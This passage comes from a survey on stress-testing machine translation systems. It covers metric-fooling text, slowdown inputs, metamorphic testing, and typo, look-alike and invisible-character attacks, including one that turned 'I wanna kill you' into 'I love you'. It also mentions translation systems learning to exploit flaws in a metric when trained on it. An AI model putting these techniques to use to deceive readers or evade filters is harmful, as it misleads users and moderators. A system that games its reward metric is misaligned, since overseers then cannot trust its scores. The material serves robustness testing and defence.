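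Metrics can also hide real failures by scoring bad translations highly. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) looked for one piece of text that COMET would rate highly as a translation of anything. They optimised a vector for high scores, turned it into text with a second network, and replaced tokens one at a time whenever that raised the score. The result for English to Japanese was a jumble of several scripts. Used as the translation of every sentence in a 2024 test set, it scored 79.1 on COMET, while real translations by an older system, M2M100, scored 71.4. On chrF, the jumble scored 2.7 and the real translations scored 21.4.

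No translation system is likely to produce that string by accident, so smaller blind spots are more worrying in practice. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) found that COMET was not sensitive enough to altered digits and names in translations. A COMET-based loss could therefore rate a wrong dose on a medicine label as a minor fault. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents varied failures in MetricX that translation systems learn to exploit when training rewards a high MetricX score.

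Deguchi and colleagues recommend using several metrics. For a worst-case test, this works best if the tester searches with one metric, such as COMET, and reports the loss on a different type of metric, such as chrF. A false 0.9 from the search metric is then less likely to end up in the reported result. The tester should also record the exact metric model and software version. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) warns that COMET scores from different technical set-ups are not comparable.

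### Output length and running time

A small change to the input can also make a system slow. Translation systems generate tokens until they produce an end-of-sentence token or reach a fixed limit, so running time depends mainly on the length of the output. In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) inserted one "b" into a German word, which increased a public translation model's running time on the sentence from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

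Their search has the same form as the one for quality, but L is the number of decoding steps. This number has no gradient, so they use a substitute. At each step they add the probability of the end-of-sentence token to the probability of the token the system chose, and they look for input changes that lower the average of these sums. They then run the system on all the candidates and keep the one with the longest output.

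Inserting one character increased the number of decoding steps by an average of 564% for a system with a limit of 512 tokens. For two systems with a limit of 200 tokens, the increases were 169% and 35%. Four existing methods that search for wrong translations increased the number of steps by at most 19%, so testing quality can't replace testing speed. Lowering the limit would reduce the maximum slowdown but cut off legitimate translations. In a collection of United Nations documents translated from Chinese to Russian, the median translation was 42 tokens long and the longest was 180.

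This loss involves no reference translation, so the changes need not preserve the input's meaning. An output that runs on to the length limit is a fault whatever the input meant. Chen and colleagues also replaced whole words, as in "Do Hello know who", and one such replacement increased the most vulnerable system's decoding steps by about 2,700%.

The substitute loss is open to the same objection as the losses on token probabilities. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) points out that this loss is computed from a single pass through the network, while in real use each new token changes the steps after it, so a lower end-of-sentence probability doesn't guarantee a longer output. It is therefore essential to measure the real length of every candidate, as Chen and colleagues do at the end. *LLMEffiChecker* (2024), a follow-up by Feng, Han and colleagues, includes a black-box version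 that needs no gradients. They tested nine models, some of which complete text or write code instead of translating. Changing one character or token raised average response times by 325% to 3,244%, depending on the model.

Many current LLMs generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a short translation can still take a long time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which one harmless-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. A tester should count reasoning tokens as well as the tokens of the translation. Token counts make a better loss than seconds, which vary with the hardware and the number of other users. Gu and colleagues stress that whether a slow answer is a failure depends on the surrounding service, including its time limits and spare capacity.

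### Matching the loss to the purpose

Many tests need two losses, a cheap one to guide the search and a more faithful one to report.

| Purpose | Loss | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on a system with accessible parameters | Σ log(1 − p) or negative log-likelihood | Translate the sentences found and score the output |
| Choosing a system for noisy text | chrF or COMET score of f(x') | Confirm the worst cases with another metric |
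| Measuring sensitivity to input changes | Niu and colleagues' ratio | Report the clean score next to it |
| Testing without references | Quality estimator, with the clean source | Have a translator read the worst cases |
| Texts where a wrong number or name is dangerous | Direct comparison of numbers and names | Allow for different ways of writing them |
| Services that must answer quickly | Number of generated tokens | Include reasoning tokens |

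## The rule for which input changes are allowed

A change belongs in the constraint set Δ only if it is valid and relevant. It is valid if a competent translator who saw only the changed sentence x' would still accept the reference y. It is relevant if ordinary users make such changes or an attacker could.

A change can meet one condition and fail the other. Turning "friendly" into "unfriendly" adds only two letters and produces a common word, but it also changes the correct translation, which would then score worse against the old reference. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that such an example defeats its own purpose. A native speaker could still translate the German text that Belinkov and Bisk scrambled, so that change was valid, but it was irrelevant to ordinary use because hardly anyone writes that way.

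The translator must judge x' alone because typing errors sometimes produce other real words. Someone who means "The staff are now friendly" may type "not" instead of "now". Users do make this slip, but no translator could detect it from the sentence, and the correct translation of what they typed is negative. Test designers can easily misjudge such cases because they know the original. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that an automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which they count as too large a change. Someone who has just read the original will recognise "apitpul" more easily than someone who hasn't.

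*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) classifies constraints more finely, into those on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and whether the text looks suspicious. Only the constraint on meaning concerns validity. Overlap belongs to the budget, while grammar and suspicion affect relevance, so whether to impose them depends on who makes the changes. Requiring correct grammar and spelling would exclude most of the errors that ordinary users make. The 2019 survey argues that such errors are unlikely to harm a real system because checking software easily detects them. Belinkov and Bisk's results suggest otherwise, since a spell checker recovered only about a third of the quality that Google Translate had lost.

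### Validity depends on the target language

Suppose the source sentence is "He is a doctor" and the change replaces "he" with "she":

| Source sentence | Finnish translation | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| He is a doctor | Hän on lääkäri | Er ist Arzt |
| She is a doctor | Hän on lääkäri | Sie ist Ärztin |

Swapping "he" and "she" in an English sentence about a doctor is a valid change when testing translation into Finnish. Finnish uses the same pronoun for men and women, so the reference translation is still correct. The swap is invalid when testing translation into German, because German marks the doctor's gender in both the pronoun and the noun, and the reference would be wrong.

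*Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (Bremerman, Ren and May, 2022) defines natural asemantic variation for a specific language pair. It sorts natural, grammatical sentences into paired clusters, one in each language, so that every sentence in one cluster is a reasonable translation of every sentence in the other. Two source sentences in the same cluster are natural asemantic variations of each other. A paraphrase may not qualify, because it may carry a nuance that the target language can express. For example, adding "Moi" to the French "Je vais à la bibliothèque" stresses the subject. Written English has no simple equivalent, so "I'm going to the library" translates both versions. Spanish can make the distinction with "Voy a la biblioteca" and "Yo voy a la biblioteca", so for Spanish the two French sentences belong in different clusters.

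One of their Japanese examples replaces "watashi", a neutral word for "I" or "me", with "ore", which men typically use. This makes no difference in English, but it can in Spanish, where a man says "Estoy cansado" for "I'm tired" and a woman says "Estoy cansada". A translator could accept either as a reference for "watashi", but only "Estoy cansado" still fits after the change to "ore". So whether a change is valid can depend on the particular reference translation as well as on the target language.

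To test systems on this kind of variation, Bremerman and colleagues used data from the language-learning company Duolingo, which lists about 300 accepted translations for each English sentence and how often learners use each one. They reversed the translation direction, using the accepted translations as source sentences and the English sentence as the reference. The Japanese test set has about 170,000 source sentences for 500 English ones.

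They measured quality with BLEU and consistency with a score of their own. To compute the consistency score, they grouped identical outputs, ranked the groups from largest to smallest, divided each group's share of the outputs by its rank and added up the results. If 1,000 variants produce one translation 750 times, a second 200 times and a third 50 times, the score is 0.75 + 0.20/2 + 0.05/3, or about 0.87. They reported the score multiplied by 100.

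The system was M2M-100, a translation model that covers many languages. They tested it as released, then after further training on Duolingo sentences, using either the most common version of each sentence or ten versions chosen at random. Each cell gives BLEU, then consistency:

| Source language | As released | Most common version | Ten random versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 49.3 / 55.8 | 52.7 / 60.6 | 65.9 / 75.7 |
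| Japanese | 44.6 / 52.4 | 55.8 / 60.0 | 65.2 / 73.8 |
| Portuguese | 49.5 / 54.7 | 51.2 / 47.3 | 67.3 / 72.3 |

Training on typical sentences helped much less than training on varied ones, and for Portuguese it made the output less consistent. The benefit of training on varied sentences also extended to languages not included in the additional training. After training on varied Hungarian, Japanese and Portuguese sentences together, the model's BLEU score on Korean rose from 45.5 to 68.5.

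The model correctly translated a Portuguese request with the usual "por favor" as "Please don't wake her up now". When the request used the rarer "por obséquio", which also means "please", the model wrote "For obsession, don't wake her up now". For one Japanese sentence about a kind of tomato, the researchers judged 52 of 92 outputs incorrect. That count is debatable because they rejected "One sort of tomato" but accepted "It is a tomato species", and they acknowledge that translators can disagree about which sentences are equivalent. Using a single reference is also a problem when the source is ambiguous. For example, a Japanese sentence that leaves out its subject might mean "She returned the book to me" or "He returned the book to me".

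Bremerman and colleagues report averages, but their data would also suit a worst-case test, since each sentence has only a few hundred versions and a test can try them all. Duolingo accepted each version, which is good evidence that the versions are valid, and the frequencies show which ones people use. However, few language pairs have data like this, and the sentences are short and simple.

### Changes that should alter the translation

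Some invalid changes affect the correct translation in a predictable way. If "Take two tablets daily" becomes "Take six tablets daily", the translation should contain the word for six and otherwise stay the same. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, uses such changes by comparing a program's outputs for related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x.

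Cho and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a rule that if certain inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) distinguishes outputs that should stay the same from outputs that should change predictably. A translation should stay the same after a natural variation that doesn't affect meaning, and change predictably after a number is replaced. Cho and colleagues found 191 relations in the literature on language tasks, including 24 for translation.

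For a predictable change, the loss can no longer compare f(x') with y. One solution is to edit the reference along with the source sentence, but then the tester must know how to translate the new word in that context. The other is to compare f(x') with f(x) and ignore the part that should differ. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, took this approach in a tool called TransRepair, which they tested on English-to-Chinese translation. It works as follows:

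1. Compile a list of word pairs that occur in similar contexts, such as "boys" and "girls". Two separate language models had to rate a pair's similarity above 0.9, which left 131,933 pairs.
2. Replace one noun, adjective or number in a source sentence with its partner from the list.
3. Discard the new sentence if the replacement changes a word's grammatical category. This removes errors such as "a good another" for "a good one".
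4. Translate both sentences and find the stretches where the translations differ.
5. Delete one differing stretch at a time from each translation, compare all the resulting versions and keep the highest similarity.
6. Report an inconsistency if that similarity is below a threshold.

For example, Google Translate translated "Men do good research in computer science" into Chinese with the phrase "very good" research, but this became "a lot of" research when "women" replaced "men". In simplified English, the two outputs are "Men did very good research" and "Women did much research". Deleting "Men" and "Women" still leaves "very good" against "much", and deleting those instead leaves "Men" against "Women". The best match shares two words out of three, a similarity of 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.963. If the second output had been "Women did very good research", deleting the first word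 of each would have made them identical, with a similarity of 1.

The tool generated 21,960 changed versions of 2,001 sentences and kept 4,692 of them. Sun and colleagues checked 400 of these by hand and found 397 suitable. One of the three failures replaced "kind" with "sort" in "He was a kind spirit". They also inspected 298 pairs of translations and found inconsistencies in 36% of those from Google Translate and 47% of those from a model they had trained themselves. A difference in tone also counted as an inconsistency, so not all of these are mistranslations.

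The design suits Chinese, which has no grammatical gender. In French, "The old house is expensive" is "La vieille maison est chère", and "The old castle is expensive" is "Le vieux château est cher". Both are correct, but they share only the word "est", so the tool would wrongly report an inconsistency. For predictable changes, too, validity depends on the target language.

*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) reverses the procedure by keeping a phrase fixed and changing the text around it. In programming, an expression is referentially transparent if its value can replace it without affecting the program. The paper's tool, Purity, extracts noun phrases from a sentence and translates each one alone and in its original context. It then counts the words in the first translation that don't appear in the second, and reports the pair if there are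 too many. It ignores word order, since a correct translation may rearrange the phrase. For example, Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly by itself, but its translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes's blood becomes bad based on a movie.

With 200 sentences from CNN articles, Purity found 123 wrong translations by Google and 142 by Bing. Under the strictest setting, which reports a pair if even one Chinese character is missing, about 79% of the reported pairs contained a real error. Tolerating two missing characters reduced the number of reports from 420 to 122 but raised the share of real errors to 94%. Most false reports arose because a word had more than one correct translation, as "parts" does in "other parts of the world".

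He and colleagues also rebuilt TransRepair and ran it on the same sentences, where only 55% to 70.5% of its reports contained an error. The comparison is not quite fair because they couldn't reproduce the original number of word pairs and had to lower the similarity threshold for pairs to 0.8. They also counted translation errors, whereas Sun and colleagues counted inconsistencies.

Changes that alter a sentence's meaning, such as replacing "friendly" with "unfriendly", are also useful in this kind of testing. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes PatInv, a tool that deliberately changes the meaning of a sentence by replacing or removing a word. If the translation stays the same, the system has probably missed the change. Because similar translations indicate failure here, these changes need a separate test with its own loss.

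The reliability of a metamorphic test depends on how it changes the input. Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to three LLMs on tasks other than translation. They checked more than 900 of the reported failures by hand and found that 62% were genuine. The most common reason for a false alarm was that the input had been changed too much or too little. Earlier studies of translation had reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%. Like a consistency score, the method also misses errors common to both outputs. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the answer to the original input was wrong but the relation still held.

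### Choosing changes for ordinary use

Validity still leaves far more changes than anyone can test. Samson Tan and colleagues advise testing one dimension of variation at a time and deciding on the dimensions together with the people the system will affect. Their framework, DOCTOR, has six steps:

1. Define the reliability requirements: the dimensions to test, the metric and the pass mark for each dimension.
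2. Turn each dimension into a set of changes that a program can sample from.
3. Construct average-case and worst-case tests.
4. Test the system and report the results.
5. Observe how the system behaves once people are using it.
6. Refine the requirements and tests.

For the first step, Samson Tan and colleagues would have linguists suggest general features of language, such as alternative spellings or switching between languages, and domain experts suggest problems specific to the task. Ethicists and social scientists would cover attributes such as gender, age and disability. Since no one can test everything, user representatives would help decide what matters most.

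The Facebook incident shows why users should be involved. A developer who doesn't speak the dialect might never think to test the greeting in the caption, but people who speak it would probably mention the greeting early on.

A dimension also has to be specific enough to test. Samson Tan and colleagues suggest "gender pronouns" instead of "gender", because a program can swap pronouns. In their main example, Singapore's education ministry requires that essay-grading software ignore spelling mistakes in words that aren't key terms when it scores historical content, but count grammatical errors when it scores grammar. Which changes are valid therefore depends partly on the system's purpose. A translation service for tourists can ignore the difference between formal and informal Japanese, but a subtitler may want to preserve it.

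They recommend that regulators keep their tests separate and hidden from developers, so that developers can't tune a system to pass. They also want feedback to continue after release, through panels of affected users or, for smaller teams, online forms.

Testing dimensions separately makes the results easier to interpret. Many attack methods replace words using a language model and change spelling, grammar and vocabulary at once. This may produce a sentence that nobody would write, and if the translation fails, the developer can't tell which change caused it.

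Bremerman and colleagues provide some evidence that the dimensions are distinct. When they trained M2M-100 on Hungarian sentences with random typos, it scored 51.3 BLEU on paraphrases, compared with 65.9 when they trained it on real paraphrases. The models trained on Japanese paraphrases did worse than the original model on noisy Japanese internet text, although that text also covered different subjects. A single score for a mixture of typos and paraphrases would hide such differences.

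But separate tests can miss failures that occur only in combination. Take these invented results:

| Permitted changes | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Dialect spellings | 0.30 |
| Missing punctuation | 0.25 |
| Both together | 0.80 |

Testing dialect and missing punctuation separately would miss the loss of 0.80 that occurs when they are combined, and many people do write in dialect without punctuation. A sensible compromise is to test each dimension separately first, then add the combinations that appear in real messages as their own dimensions.

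Samson Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has limits. An automatic test for a dialect may generate sentences that its speakers would never use, and they know of no way to guarantee that it won't. They also regard the choice of which dimensions to prioritize as a question of values and power that technical experts can't settle alone.

### Choosing changes for a security test

Attackers don't keep to one dimension, and they don't need to write like ordinary users. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that a security test should begin with what a realistic attacker wants and is able to do. They distinguish five degrees of freedom. Their own examples mostly involve images and sound, but each has a counterpart in translation:

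| The attacker's input must | Possible attack on a translation system |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | Replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one of the same shape |
| Keep the content of a given original | Respell a particular threat so that readers understand it but a moderator sees a harmless translation |
| Look like a normal input | Write any ordinary-looking message that the system turns into an insult |
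| Convey a certain kind of content | Advertise a scam in whatever wording gets past a filter that reads translations |
| Meet no requirement | Send any text that makes the service slow |

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed the input to look identical. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to evade automatic filters, and their viewers tolerate the result. Readers of a threat or a scam may also tolerate odd spelling. Scrambled letters are therefore relevant to a test against attackers, though not to a test of ordinary use.

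In the last three rows of the table, the attacker can write the input from scratch. Without an original sentence x, a limit on the number of edits doesn't describe what the attacker can do. The tester has to specify what the message must convey and judge the translation against that.

Timing is another difference. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, because the defender can then train on examples of the attack. Developers have the same advantage when the list of test changes is published. A good score on the list may reflect progress for ordinary users, whose habits don't depend on the system, but it is weak evidence that the system will withstand an attacker who studies the finished version and looks for changes the list left out.

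The two approaches conflict less than they seem. Samson Tan and colleagues accept that attacks that mix dimensions can help test a system against malicious users. Gilmer and colleagues direct their criticism at research that claims to improve security, and accept that there are other reasons to study small changes. Problems arise when one test has to serve both purposes. A constraint set wide enough for an attacker will produce failures on text that almost no customer would send, and fixing those failures could make ordinary translations worse. A set that reflects ordinary use, however, is of little use for assessing security.

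Before designing a security test, it also helps to ask whether an attacker would bother with the translation system. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about research on stickers that cause self-driving cars to misread stop signs, since knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Similarly, someone who wants to spread a false translation of a politician's post can edit a screenshot.

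## Kinds of change to put in the constraint set

A few lines of code can generate most kinds of change. Rejecting the edits that alter the meaning takes more work, because each kind of change alters it in different ways.

### Typing errors

A typing error replaces, adds, omits or swaps characters in a word, so it tests whether a system still recognises the word when its tokens change. The typical errors depend on the keyboard layout. The key to the right of "a" is "s" on an English keyboard but "z" on a French one, so a list of typical errors from English keyboards is of little use for French.

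Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a typo generator called MulTypo from the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. It has four operations:

| Operation | Rule | "tablets" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A neighbouring key instead of the right one | "tablrts" |
| Insertion | An extra character after the right one | "tabnlets" |
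| Deletion | One character missing | "tablts" |
| Swap | Two adjacent characters that different hands type | "talbets" |

MulTypo picks each word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, and favours the middle and end of the word, where people make more mistakes. It never changes numbers, so in "Take two tablets daily" it skips "two", and the first typo has a 38% chance of landing in "tablets" and a 29% chance of landing in "Take". These probabilities matter only for an average-case test. In a worst-case test, a tester can try every possible one-typo change to a short sentence. A seven-letter word allows seven deletions, at most six swaps and, with about five neighbouring keys per letter, some 35 replacements and 35 insertions.

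At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in a set of sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a generator that used the same operations but did not use the keyboard layout. In English, the judges rated an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from the other generator. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages but slightly worse in Arabic, so its Arabic results deserve less trust.

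Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open LLMs with up to 13 billion parameters on translation and four other tasks. With one typo for every ten words, the Gemma models' average score across all tasks fell by 11.9% in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and only 1.5% in German, and rose slightly in English. Typos likewise harmed Gemma's translations from English less than its translations into English. Good results on English typos are therefore weak evidence of robustness to Bengali ones. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% on average and the largest 3.7%, so the leading commercial systems may lose less than these figures suggest.

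The source of the typos also affects the result. With seven typos for every ten words, one Gemma model's translation score was 29.7 for MulTypo errors, 24.2 for errors that ignored the keyboard and 22.5 for errors from Wikipedia's edit history. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so part of the drop in score for Wikipedia errors comes from changes that don't belong in Δ.

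MulTypo covers only physical keyboards and alphabetic scripts. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing from a list of characters, so a slip produces a real but wrong word. The words for "eyesight" (视力) and "power" (势力), for example, sound the same. On phones, autocorrect can also replace a misspelling with the wrong word.

Typos most often change the meaning when they produce another real word or number. No translator can tell that "21 mg" should have been "12 mg", so the constraint set should exclude typos in digits. MulTypo also excludes typos in number words, which is stricter than a translation test needs. It rules out "tow" for "two", which readers can easily correct. That typo did the most damage of any single permitted edit in the earlier example. A dictionary check can flag typos that are real words, but a person then has to decide which of them a translator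 could still understand.

Some tests also delete or shuffle whole words. *Lius* (2026) describes a translation model for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. Given "emudian", a misspelling of the Indonesian word for "then", the model produced a suitable phrase. When the testers deleted words, its output sometimes included unrelated words such as "bini" (wife). But deleting a word usually removes part of the meaning, so the original reference translation is no longer a fair standard.

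With LLMs, typos can also occur in the instruction that asks for a translation. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that such errors affected all the models it tested to a similar degree. At high error rates, one model treated its input as a cipher. Typos in the instruction are worth testing for a chatbot whose users write their own instructions. In a product with a fixed instruction, the typos should go only into x, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

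### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many characters that look alike and some that don't show up at all. Two texts can therefore look the same on screen and still give a translation system different input. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used four operations of this kind:

| Operation | Edit to the stored text | What the reader sees |
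|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | Insert a character with no width | No difference |
| Look-alike | Replace a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" | No difference, or a very slight one |
| Reordering | Store characters in another order, with control characters that restore the order on screen | No difference |
| Deletion | Insert a letter followed by a backspace | No difference |

Putting a Cyrillic "а" into "paypal" changed Google Translate's Russian output from "PayPal" to the word for "dad". In another example, the reader saw "Send money to account 1234", but the system received the digits in reverse and translated the account number as 4321. This is serious because anyone who compares the translation with the text on screen will think the system invented the number.

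Boucher and colleagues' main translation experiment used 500 sentences and an English-to-French model from Facebook, with up to five edits per sentence. A black-box search kept a population of 32 candidate edits, combined them over ten rounds and selected those that changed the translation most, which took about seven minutes per sentence. They then measured the damage with BLEU against the reference. The search could therefore select an edit that only reworded the translation harmlessly, but that edit would have less effect on the reported score. Across all the language tasks they tried, one edit significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three made most models useless. In a smaller test on Google's and Microsoft's translation services, edits found on one service also worked on the other.

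In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested twelve commercial language services with invisible characters and found that eleven were vulnerable. When they put an invisible character between every two visible ones, Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you".

These results are out of date. Both teams reported the problem to the companies, and current LLMs recognise many look-alikes. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that they still miss some. The study aimed to make exam questions hard for LLMs but readable for students. It asked a model to identify individual look-alikes and kept those that people could read but the model couldn't name. Gemini failed to identify one variant of the digit 7. A translation system might still infer such a character from the rest of the sentence,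 so a tester would have to try it in context.

The edits usually preserve the meaning, because a human translator reads what is on the screen. But some look-alikes are visibly different in common fonts, and the zero-width non-joiner, one of the characters Boucher and colleagues inserted, is part of normal Persian spelling. These edits are mainly relevant to attackers, although text pasted from a web page can also contain invisible characters by accident. They are easy to automate because TextAttack, a public library for testing language models, includes all four operations and the search.

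A service can remove many of these characters before they reach the model, so the test should run on the complete service. Otherwise it may report failures that no user could cause. Look-alikes are the hardest to remove. *Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's procedures for converting equivalent characters to a common form, but these don't merge Latin and Cyrillic letters that merely look the same. Boucher and colleagues tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with character recognition. This stopped every attack that used the other three operations and most of those that used look-alikes, but reading errors lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%.

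### Punctuation and capitals

Many people leave out the full stop at the end of a message or add an exclamation mark. Jwalapuram (2023), in *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, tested how such habits affect Google, DeepL and Microsoft translations from German, Japanese and Ukrainian into English. The only edits were adding or deleting one full stop, exclamation mark or question mark at the end of a sentence.

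If x' has an extra full stop, a good translation will probably have one too, but the reference won't, so the scoring had to be corrected. In a check on German sentences, adding a full stop to an otherwise perfect copy lowered BLEU by 9.7 points and COMET by 7.5, on a scale where the perfect copy scored 124.7. It lowered chrF by only 0.3. Before scoring, Jwalapuram therefore removed any final punctuation mark from the translation of x' that the translation of x lacked. Adding the mark to the reference instead would have worked less well, because the extra matching character raises the score.

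This table gives the percentage of sentences for which the two translations still differed substantially after the reset (a chrF score below 75 when compared with each other):

| Source language and added mark | Google | DeepL | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, full stop | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| German, question mark | 13.5 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Japanese, full stop | 24.3 | 30.7 | 20.6 |
| Japanese, question mark | 28.0 | 35.8 | 25.4 |
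| Ukrainian, full stop | 0.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
| Ukrainian, question mark | 23.9 | 20.8 | 22.1 |

A full stop changed between a fifth and a third of the translations from Japanese but hardly affected average quality. The chrF score against the reference rose by 0.2 for DeepL and Microsoft and stayed the same for Google. Many of the changes were stylistic, as the systems tended to write in headline style without a full stop, probably because headlines in their training data don't have one. A consistency loss would count all of these changes as failures.

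The averages also hide some real errors. DeepL translated a Japanese title as "Tips for cleaning android hardware". Adding an exclamation mark to the title changed the translation to "Androids, tips on how to clean up your hardware" and lowered the chrF score by 19 points. A worst-case test would pick out that sentence.

Question marks are the least safe of the three marks. Adding one to the German for "Deauthorize the reader" changed the translation to "Are you deauthorizing the reader?" This correctly translates the changed sentence, but the chrF score against the old reference fell from 65.5 to 52.7. Deleting a question mark is safer in Japanese, where the particle か often marks a question anyway. Full stops and exclamation marks rarely change the meaning, so they can go into Δ for most languages.

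The translations date from December 2022, and all three services have changed since then. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which punctuation noise still affected LLMs, though on mathematical problems.

The capitalization edit puts a whole message in lower case or upper case. People write both ways, and a tokenizer usually splits a word in capitals differently from the same word in lower case. The edit changes the meaning when capitals distinguish two words. In lower case, "AIDS" becomes the "aids" of "hearing aids". In German, "Sie" in the middle of a sentence is the polite word for "you", while "sie" means "she" or "they". BLEU and chrF normally treat "DOCTOR" and "doctor" as different, so when the output is in capitals, the simplest solution is to put both the output and the reference in lower case before scoring.

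### Inflection, dialect and mixed languages

An inflection edit replaces a word with another form of the same word, such as "go" with "goes" or "went". It tests how a system handles the grammar of language learners and nonstandard dialects. Jwalapuram quotes an example from 2020 work by Samson Tan and colleagues, in which "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" Three words changed, but the question is still clear.

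These edits are easy to generate from a list of word forms, and there are few enough to try them all. If five words in a sentence have four forms each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, including the original. But a program that combines forms freely will also produce sentences that no learner or dialect speaker would, possibly including the example above. A more realistic generator would use only the errors that a particular group makes, such as "she go" for "she goes".

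Tense and number are the usual causes of invalid edits. "He stop the tablets yesterday" is clear because of "yesterday", but without that word a translator can't tell whether he has stopped already. So a program should change a tense only if another word in the sentence fixes the time. Whether a change in number is valid depends on the target language. "Take the tablet" and "Take the tablets" can have the same translation in Chinese, which usually doesn't mark plurals on nouns, but they need different ones in French.

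A dialect edit replaces standard words, spellings or constructions with local ones. In Scotland and northern England, "My child is ill" might become "My bairn is poorly". The greeting in the Facebook incident shows how much such words can matter. A word list can produce the edits, but some words mean different things in different places. Many people in northern England call their evening meal "tea", so if a program changes "Take one tablet after dinner" to "after tea", a translator from elsewhere may reasonably think it means the drink. Speakers of the dialect therefore have to check both the word list and the edited sentences.

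To test mixed languages, the edit replaces a word or phrase with its equivalent in another language that the writers also use. The test is easier when that language is also the target language. In "Ich habe morgen ein Meeting", a German sentence with an English noun, a system translating into English only has to copy the noun, while one translating into Polish has to recognise a word from a third language. Real messages are a better source of examples than random replacement, which imitates bilingual writing poorly because people tend to switch languages at certain points in a sentence and for certain words.

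### Synonyms and paraphrases

A synonym edit replaces a word with another of the same meaning, to test whether a system depends on particular wording. Testers often find candidates with word embeddings, which are vectors that a model learns from the contexts in which words occur. They treat words with similar vectors as near in meaning, but opposites and alternatives can also have similar vectors because they often occur in the same contexts. TransRepair's list, for example, paired "boys" with "girls".

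Language models have a similar weakness. If "tablets" is masked in "Take two tablets daily", a model might suggest "pills", "capsules" or "walks". All three are fluent, but only "pills" keeps the reference correct. Cheng and colleagues' replacement of "he" with "she" was the same kind of error. Automatic methods are therefore good at finding candidates but can't determine which ones belong in Δ. For a narrow subject, a short list of pairs approved by a translator is safer.

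A paraphrase changes the wording or structure of a whole sentence. "The clinic moved your appointment to Friday" might become "Your appointment is now on Friday, because the clinic moved it". Paraphrase is highly relevant because people rarely choose exactly the words a test writer would. Kalikman and colleagues found that it still lowers recent systems' translation quality.

Testers can generate paraphrases by translating a sentence into another language and back, or by asking an LLM. Both methods tend to produce common wording, so they may miss rare expressions such as the Portuguese "por obséquio", which caused one of the failures in Bremerman and colleagues' data.

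Boucher and colleagues object that paraphrasing often changes the meaning enough for people to notice. Usually the paraphrase drops or adds a small part of the meaning. For example, "Take this tablet with food" looks close to "You may take this tablet with food", but it turns permission into an order. Even when the meaning is intact, chrF will fall if the translation follows the new structure and the reference follows the old one, although both are correct. For paraphrases, several references or a neural metric work better than chrF with a single reference.

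### Real posts and messages

Real posts contain slang, abbreviations, emojis and spelling errors in the combinations that people actually use. The main annual translation competition has used them in several ways. Specia, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, report tests on comments by Wikipedia editors, posts from the discussion site Reddit and sentences from a public speech collection. Professional translators looked for "catastrophic" errors, meaning those that change the meaning in a critical way, such as reversing a negation, altering a number or creating a health risk. They checked 400 translations per system for each test set and language pair. The figures are percentages of sentences in which they flagged at least one such error:

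| Test set | Systems | Human reference translations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 49–76 | 23 |
| Reddit posts | 36–51 | 16–18 |
| Speech collection | 6–15 | 4 |

The Wikipedia figures are high partly because Specia and colleagues favoured comments that were likely to be mistranslated. They translated about 17,000 comments with their own model and gave preference to those for which automatic checks suggested trouble, such as an insult that appeared only in the translation. That made the test set hardest for systems that resembled their model. The raters also flagged too much, as the rates for the human translations show. Specia and colleagues suspect that some raters marked insults as errors even when the original contained the same insult. The systems are now out of date, but the list of critical errors is still useful for deciding what a test should check.

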